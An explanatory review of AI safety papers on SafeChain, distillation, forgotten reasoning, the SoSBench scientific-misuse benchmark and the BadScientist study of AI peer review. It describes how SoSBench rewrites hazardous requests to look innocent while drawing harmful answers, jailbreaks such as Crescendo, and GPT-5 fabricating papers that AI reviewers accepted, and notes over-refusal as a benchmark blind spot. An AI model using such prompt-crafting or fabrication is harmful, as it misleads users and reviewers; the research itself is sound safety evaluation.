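SafeChain made both models safer and largely preserved their reasoning. The paper claims that performance was preserved on all benchmarks, but R1-7B scored lower on AIME and R1-8B scored lower on MATH-500. R1-7B's drop on AIME amounts to only two of the 30 questions. The safety reasoning probably contributed little to the rise on HumanEval, because the GPT-3.5 answers produced nearly the same rise.

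Training on SafeChain made R1-7B only modestly safer, and the model still responded unsafely to almost half of the plain harmful requests. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers nearly eliminated unsafe responses but made the model much worse at programming. One possible reason is that short answers teach a reasoning model to skip its chain of thought, much as ZeroThink does. SafeChain's scores may also be slightly inflated, since Llama Guard both selected the training data and graded the results.

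Jiang and colleagues tried to save money by having R1-7B write some of its own training responses. When it wrote 20% of them, its StrongReject score fell from 53.4% to 43.8%, a loss of more than half the gain. They describe the improvement as maintained, but saving at most $40 out of $200 hardly seems worth that loss.

The ICLR 2025 Workshop on Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment accepted *SafeChain* (2025) as an oral presentation, and Jiang lists an honorable mention from the same workshop. The safety of reasoning models has since become its own field. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys it, and *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026), presented at ACL 2026, studies possible remedies empirically.

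### Which teacher suits which student

SafeChain used a large model to teach small ones. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, that a large model can be the wrong choice of teacher when the aim is to make a model follow instructions well. Jiang is second of five authors on the paper, which appeared at NAACL 2025.

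The experiments mainly used 100,000 instructions from *Magpie* (2024), an earlier paper with Xu as first and Jiang as second of seven authors. Magpie gives an aligned model only the opening of a user's turn. The model then writes a plausible request and answers it, which produces training data without human-written examples.

Xu and colleagues had 20 "teacher" models answer the same instructions, then fine-tuned five small base models on each teacher's answers. An LLM judge compared these students' responses with those of GPT-4 models. Larger models were often worse teachers than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost all students, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion was better than the 405-billion version. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 was a worse teacher than all six open models. Xu and colleagues suspect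 that this was because its answers were short and the judge favored longer ones, so the result may reflect the judge's bias as much as GPT-4's quality as a teacher.

Their explanation is compatibility. A university textbook may be excellent and still be a poor way to teach a child. To predict the best teacher without training a student on every dataset, they propose the compatibility-adjusted reward:

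CAR = r / (1 + β × L)

Here *r* is the average score the teacher's answers get from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. *L* is the average loss, which is higher when the student, before any fine-tuning, assigns the teacher's text a lower probability. β sets how much the loss counts, and Xu and colleagues used 3. As an invented example, suppose one teacher has a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0, and another has a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.7. The first scores 12 / 4 = 3.0 and the second 10 / 3.1 = 3.2, so the formula favors the second teacher despite its lower reward.

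Xu and colleagues correlated the predicted ranking of teachers with the real one, where 1 means identical order. Their measure averaged 0.889 and had the highest correlation for four of the five students. But the best reward model alone reached 0.871, while the other two reached 0.804 and 0.566, so choosing a good reward model mattered much more than adjusting for compatibility.

The study largely left out mathematics and complex reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied these in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, with Jiang as fourth of eight authors. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. They compared training on short solutions with training on long chains of thought, using two teacher models of the same size. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 3 billion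 parameters with solutions from one with 72 billion. These are the scores for the Qwen students.

| Student size | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
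| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short reasoning, while larger ones learned more from long reasoning. The Llama models showed the same change between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, since only the smallest students did clearly worse with the large teacher. Small models specialized in mathematics had less trouble with long reasoning, and Li and colleagues suggest that other small models lack the necessary background knowledge.

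Their remedy, Mix Distillation, combines one part long reasoning with four parts short, or one part from the large teacher with four from the small. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with the first mixture and 45.8 with the second. The first mixture scored 5.6 points higher than long reasoning alone, but only 2.5 points higher than short reasoning alone.

In SafeChain, by contrast, adding a small teacher's responses made the student less safe. R1-7B is larger than the size at which long reasoning became useful, and safety may also depend on different qualities in the teacher, so the mathematics results can't be applied directly to safety training.

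### Solutions lost during training

Fine-tuning can make a model lose some abilities even when the data is suitable and the average score rises. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* that, on average, more than 20% of a fine-tuned model's final errors were on questions that an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) had solved. Jiang is third of eight authors on this ACL 2026 paper, which also concerns capability.

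In an earlier version, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models, saved eight checkpoints from each run and tested every one. After reinforcement learning, the general 7-billion-parameter model solved 73.8% of the questions in MATH-500, but it had solved 89.6% at one or more checkpoints. Their forgetting score is the difference, 15.8% of all questions, which is equivalent to 60% of the final model's errors.

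The highest forgetting scores, up to 56.1 points, come from the science test GPQA, and lucky guesses could explain much of them. Each GPQA question has four choices, so a model that guessed independently at eight checkpoints would answer 90% of the questions correctly at least once. The mathematics results are more convincing because lucky guesses are much rarer there.

Temporal Sampling uses the old checkpoints to recover lost solutions. Instead of drawing every attempt from the final model, the software takes the first from the latest checkpoint, the second from the one before it, and so on in rotation. If checkpoint *j* solves a question with probability *r_j* and gets *k_j* attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is:

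1 − (1 − r_1)^k_1 × (1 − r_2)^k_2 × … × (1 − r_t)^k_t

Suppose the final model solves a question 1% of the time and an earlier checkpoint solves it 30% of the time (these figures are also invented). Eight attempts with the final model have about an 8% chance of at least one success, and splitting the eight attempts evenly between the two raises that chance to about 77%.

Spreading 64 attempts over eight checkpoints raised the general 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on the AMC mathematics contest and 4 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, this method reached 22.5% with five attempts, while the final model alone needed 64.

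Those gains are based on counting a question as solved if any attempt is right, which helps only a user who can recognize the right answer. When Li and colleagues took the most common answer instead, the gains were still more than 8, 7 and 7 points. When a reward model chose the answer, the gains were more than 7, 8 and 1 points. The method needs no further training, but it requires saved checkpoints, and developers often release only the final model. Storing eight full checkpoints also takes eight times the space of one. Li and colleagues reduce this with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, so each checkpoint stores only those.

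## Tests of scientific misuse and of AI peer review

Most of the requests SafeChain used to test reasoning models take little specialist knowledge to understand. Scientific requests can be harder to judge, because the danger may lie in a technical name that the model has to recognize. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse dangerous requests that use such technical terms. Jiang shares first authorship equally with Fengbo Ma of the University of Georgia, and the paper, which has eleven authors, appeared at ICLR 2026. A second project, BadScientist, tests whether AI reviewers accept fabricated research papers. Both projects rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models.

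### Building SoSBench

SoSBench has 3,000 prompts, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The team took its hazard terms from official documents. For chemistry, they used a US fire-safety standard and kept only substances with the highest rating for both flammability and instability. Physics terms came from rules on transporting radioactive material and from US weapons laws, and pharmacology terms came from lists of controlled drugs. Medicine and psychology terms came from standard classifications of disease and mental disorder. These terms name illnesses and, in medicine, body parts, so in these two subjects, which make up a third of the prompts, the danger comes from the request rather than the term.

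The team then looked up chemicals and drugs in PubChem, a public database, and added formulas, trade names and other synonyms that take more expertise to recognize. They put the terms into request templates, some from an older safety test called AdvBench and some of their own based on real incidents. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the requests for variety, with instructions to keep the hazard term and make each request look innocent to a layperson but harmful to an expert.

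Three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, answered every prompt, and the classifier Llama Guard graded the answers. A prompt's score *s* is the number of models, from 0 to 3, that gave a harmful answer. The software kept working on each term until one of its prompts scored 3 or the rounds ran out. In each round it chose one of the term's prompts to rewrite, with probability proportional to *s* + 1. If a term had three prompts with scores of 0, 1 and 2, their chances would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The team excluded prompts for terms that never drew a harmful answer, reasoning that stronger models would either refuse them or lack the knowledge to answer.

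GPT-4.1 sorted the finished prompts by type of risk, putting 41% under illegal behavior, 26% under unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, 15% under misinformation, 12% under the promotion of self-harm and 4% under violence and terrorism. A high score on SoSBench therefore mostly reflects how a model responds to prompts that aren't about weapons.

### Results for 26 models

The main measure is the policy violation rate, the share of prompts to which a model gives a response that breaks the stated policy:

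PVR = (number of violating responses) / (number of prompts)

The judge, GPT-5, counts a response as a violation if it gives practical help with the harmful activity or goes along with its harmful premise. Refusals, safe alternatives and encyclopedic facts do not count. The judge also reads the chain of thought where the developer shows it, but generally rates a response as safe if it ends with a clear refusal. SafeChain was stricter, since it graded the reasoning separately.

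The table shows 13 of the 26 results that Jiang and colleagues list on the project's website. The 26 include results for three Claude models with and without thinking, their reasoning mode.

| Model | All subjects | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 14.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, without thinking | 17.7% | 28.8% |
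| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 41.8% |
| o3 | 23.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 42.7% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.8% | 93.4% |
| Grok-3 | 84.0% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 87.8% | 97.2% |

Each overall rate comes with a 90% confidence interval, which allows for the chance that a different sample of similar prompts would have given a different result. For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the margin is:

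1.645 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For GPT-4.1, 0.503 × 0.497 / 3,000 is about 0.0000833, and its square root is 0.00913. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.015, the stated margin of 1.5 percentage points. The formula treats the judge's decisions as correct, so the margin does not account for grading errors.

Pharmacology was the worst subject for 24 of the 26 models. The average violation rate was 68% in pharmacology and 42% in chemistry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers paid less attention to some subjects because earlier safety tests covered them less well than biology and chemistry. Another possible reason is that many controlled drugs have legitimate medical uses, so harmful questions about them look more like ordinary ones.

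Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 4 Maverick scored 34.8% and the smaller Llama 4 Scout 58.1%, but Qwen3 did slightly worse at 235 billion parameters (83.8%) than at 32 billion (79.9%). Jiang and colleagues argue that a larger model usually has both more of the knowledge needed for a harmful answer and better alignment, so the result depends on which grows faster. Specialist training did not help either. BioMistral, a biomedical model, scored 91.5%, higher than any of the 26.

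Thinking made all three Claude models safer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's violation rate fell from 42.7% to 14.1%. But when the team raised the limit on reasoning, violations increased in models that show their reasoning and fell slightly in models that hide it. A longer visible chain of thought gives the model more chances to write something harmful, as SafeChain had also found. The comparison between reasoning models and others is not quite even, because the team let reasoning models write up to 5,120 tokens and the others up to 512.

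SoSBench's prompts contain no jailbreaks, so the team separately tested three jailbreak attacks on 300 of the prompts. One attack raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate of harmful responses from 28% to 88%. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI's o4-mini changed much less under the same three attacks, from 23% to between 19% and 30%. A later test used Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns, and raised the rate above 90% for every model tested.

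### How far the scores depend on the test

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported a rate of 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier version, which rose to 84.9% in the final one, probably because the judge changed. The first version used GPT-4.1 with a short definition of unsafe content, and the final version uses GPT-5 with the longer policy described above. All 23 entries that appear in both versions went up, as expected if the new judge was stricter. About half of DeepSeek-R1's increase came from chemistry, where its rate rose from 65.4% to 83.4%.

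Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 42.9% to 83.8%, while no other entry rose by more than 7.4 points. In the first version, it had already scored 72% on the 300-prompt subset, so something probably went wrong in its original full run.

The new judge also reduced the measured benefit of unlearning, a technique that tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on the open model Mixtral, the rate of harmful responses fell from 76.3% to 61.4% in the first version of the paper, but only from 80.6% to 77.5% in the final version.

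To choose the first judge, the authors labeled a sample of six models' responses, leaving out any responses they were unsure about. GPT-4.1 agreed with their labels 85.4% of the time and Llama Guard 85.0%. They report that GPT-5 later matched human labels best. Even so, a judge that is wrong on one clear case in seven could easily shift a score by more than 1.5 points. GPT-5 also graded its own responses, which may have helped its score.

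Experts find these judgments difficult too. For *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral researchers grade responses to 173 dangerous questions. The graders' agreement on a single harm score was only 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was higher when they rated how usable the instructions were (0.81) and how much the response added to public knowledge (0.77).

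SciHazard therefore combines those two ratings:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

*H* is the danger of the question from 1 to 5, and *R* is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. *E* and *N* rate usability and added risk from 1 to 4. An answer to a level 3 question, rated 4 for usability and 2 for added risk, would score 3 × 6/8, or 2.25. SoSBench would count that answer as a violation, the same as a far more dangerous one. Li and colleagues also found that SoSBench's prompts lean toward the lower danger levels, which fits the small share of prompts on violence and terrorism.

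Filtering the prompts through three weak models removes requests that are easy to refuse, which makes differences between strong models easier to see. But it also means that GPT-4.1's 50.3% is a rate on prompts chosen partly because other models had answered them badly, so it can't be read as the rate for dangerous scientific questions in general. The filter could also put larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at a disadvantage if they share weaknesses with the smaller models in their families. Shared weaknesses can't fully explain the high scores, because Grok-3 belongs to none of those families and did as badly as Qwen3.

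SoSBench also has no harmless prompts. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score of 0%, although it would be useless to a chemist. SciHazard includes 600 harmless questions that reuse alarming words from its dangerous ones but ask about defense, detection or emergency response. *SafeSci*, another 2026 benchmark, also measures needless refusal and found that it varied between models. The benchmark has about 250,000 test items and uses objective scoring instead of an LLM's opinion. *SafeSci* argues that the safety of a scientific question often depends on context, which a single prompt may not provide.

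Other researchers can run SoSBench through Inspect Evals, the UK government's public collection of AI tests. Its documentation for the benchmark lists GPT-4.1 as the default judge, as in the 2025 version of the paper. Scores produced with this default are likely to be lower than under the final method, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

The newest models in the SoSBench results date from August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *ForesightSafety Bench*. They tested 22 models, including versions of Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and nearly all did well on basic content safety but considerably worse on scientific safety. However, DeepSeek's models ranked close to the safest overall, while in SoSBench they were among the worst. The two tests used different model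 versions and prompts, and a ranking from one evidently can't substitute for a ranking from the other.

SoSBench also leaves out models with web search. Li and colleagues found that "deep research" agents, which search for and combine information from many sources, had an average harm score 32.3% higher than that of ordinary language models. SoSBench may therefore understate the risk from models that can search the web.

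### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

AI systems can now write whole research papers, and some conferences and researchers have tried using language models to review papers. If both writing and review are automated, a paper could be accepted without anyone checking that its experiments took place. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *BadScientist*. Jiang and Yichen Feng are equal first authors of the six-author paper, which won an award at Agents4Science and later appeared at ACL 2026.

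GPT-5 wrote papers on 25 machine learning topics without running experiments, and invented the data, figures and results. It used five methods of making a paper more persuasive, separately and all together, and wrote about 100 papers for each of these six setups. It had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, each reviewed every paper once, and the software averaged their overall scores out of 10.

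An average score means little without a standard for acceptance, so Jiang and colleagues had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They chose the 200 to match the full set of submissions in human scores and outcomes, and derived two thresholds:

- At 7, the models accepted about the same share of papers as the conference, which was 31.73%.
- At 6.667, at least half of the papers at or above the threshold were ones that the conference had accepted.

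With three whole-number scores, these thresholds correspond to totals of 21 and 20, so they differ by a single point from a single reviewer.

| Method | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated results | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Misleading statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
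| Flawed proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even at the stricter threshold, every method did at least as well as the average real submission. Moving the threshold by one point changed acceptance rates by 15 to 18 percentage points, so the exact rates are less certain than the general result.

The paper's abstract reports acceptance rates of up to 82.0%, the rate for overstated results at the lower threshold. At the stricter threshold, the highest rate was 67.0%.

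The last column counts the concerns about research integrity, such as signs of made-up results, that GPT-5 found in the written reviews. Nearly all were in reviews by o3, which included them for 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the method. The other two included them for at most 8.2%.

The AI reviewers often raised a concern about a paper but still scored it high enough for acceptance. o3 did this for 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. The figure for o4-mini reached 100% with three methods, but it flagged so few papers that some of those results probably rest on only two or three. o3's results are stronger evidence that the concerns had little effect on the models' scores.

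### Why adding reviewers does not solve the problem

Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging several independent reviews makes a decision more reliable. If *M* reviewers have equal weight, the chance of a wrong decision is at most:

exp(−Mγ² / [2σ² + (2/3)(b − a)γ])

Here γ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's scores, and *b* − *a* is the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, with γ and σ both equal to 1, the upper limit on the error rate is 69% for three reviewers and 2% for 30. Error rates in the team's simulations were much lower.

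But the formula counts a decision as "wrong" if it differs from what the same panel would decide if its random variation averaged out, whether or not that decision would be correct. Suppose a fabricated paper deserves a 4, every model overrates it by 3 points, and individual scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. One reviewer will typically give it between 6 and 8. The average of 100 reviewers will be very close to 7, because adding reviewers reduces the random variation but not the 3-point error they share.

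The simulations could not reveal this problem because they gave each reviewer independent random errors. One company made all the real reviewers and the model that wrote the papers, so the reviewers may well have shared weaknesses. A panel of models from different developers might do better, but the study did not include one.

### Detecting fabricated papers

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. In one, the models checked for fabrication as part of the review, and in the other, they only checked for fabrication. The best result came from o3 on the combined task, where it caught 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of the real ones. With the same instructions, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 caught none. When o3 only checked for fabrication, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but flagged 84% of the real ones.

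Adding the check increased the share of papers about which at least one model raised a concern from 57.3% to 86.0%, but it also increased acceptance at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%. These figures combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show how many of the additional acceptances were mistakes.

Half the papers in this test were fabricated, presumably a far larger share than a conference would receive. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submissions were fabricated and that o3's best rates held.

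| | Papers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 50 | 50 × 0.816 ≈ 41 |
| Real | 950 | 950 × 0.449 ≈ 427 |
| Total | 1,000 | 468 |

Of the 468 flags, 41, or about 9%, would be correct. The other 427 would fall on honest authors' papers, and the detector would still miss nine fabricated papers.

Jiang and colleagues did not test hidden instructions to the reviewer, forged credentials or papers tailored to a particular review system, all of which could help a dishonest author. They also did not test human reviewers or AI reviewers that can search the literature or run code, which could catch more fabrications. The thresholds come from one machine learning conference, and other fields may have different standards. The AI reviewers in the study are models from 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

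Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences tell authors and reviewers when they use AI, keep records of the models' inputs and outputs, and have people examine every flagged paper. A flagged paper could be accepted only if a senior reviewer overrode the flag, even if it scored well. They also want authors to be able to appeal, because a flag is a reason to check a paper, not proof of misconduct. False alarms may be more common for people who write in a second language or an unusual style.

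With the detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested, people would have to examine 47% of all submissions in the example above. The researchers warn about this unpaid work and advise conferences to adjust the threshold for flagging over time, based on false alarms, missed fabrications and the results of appeals.
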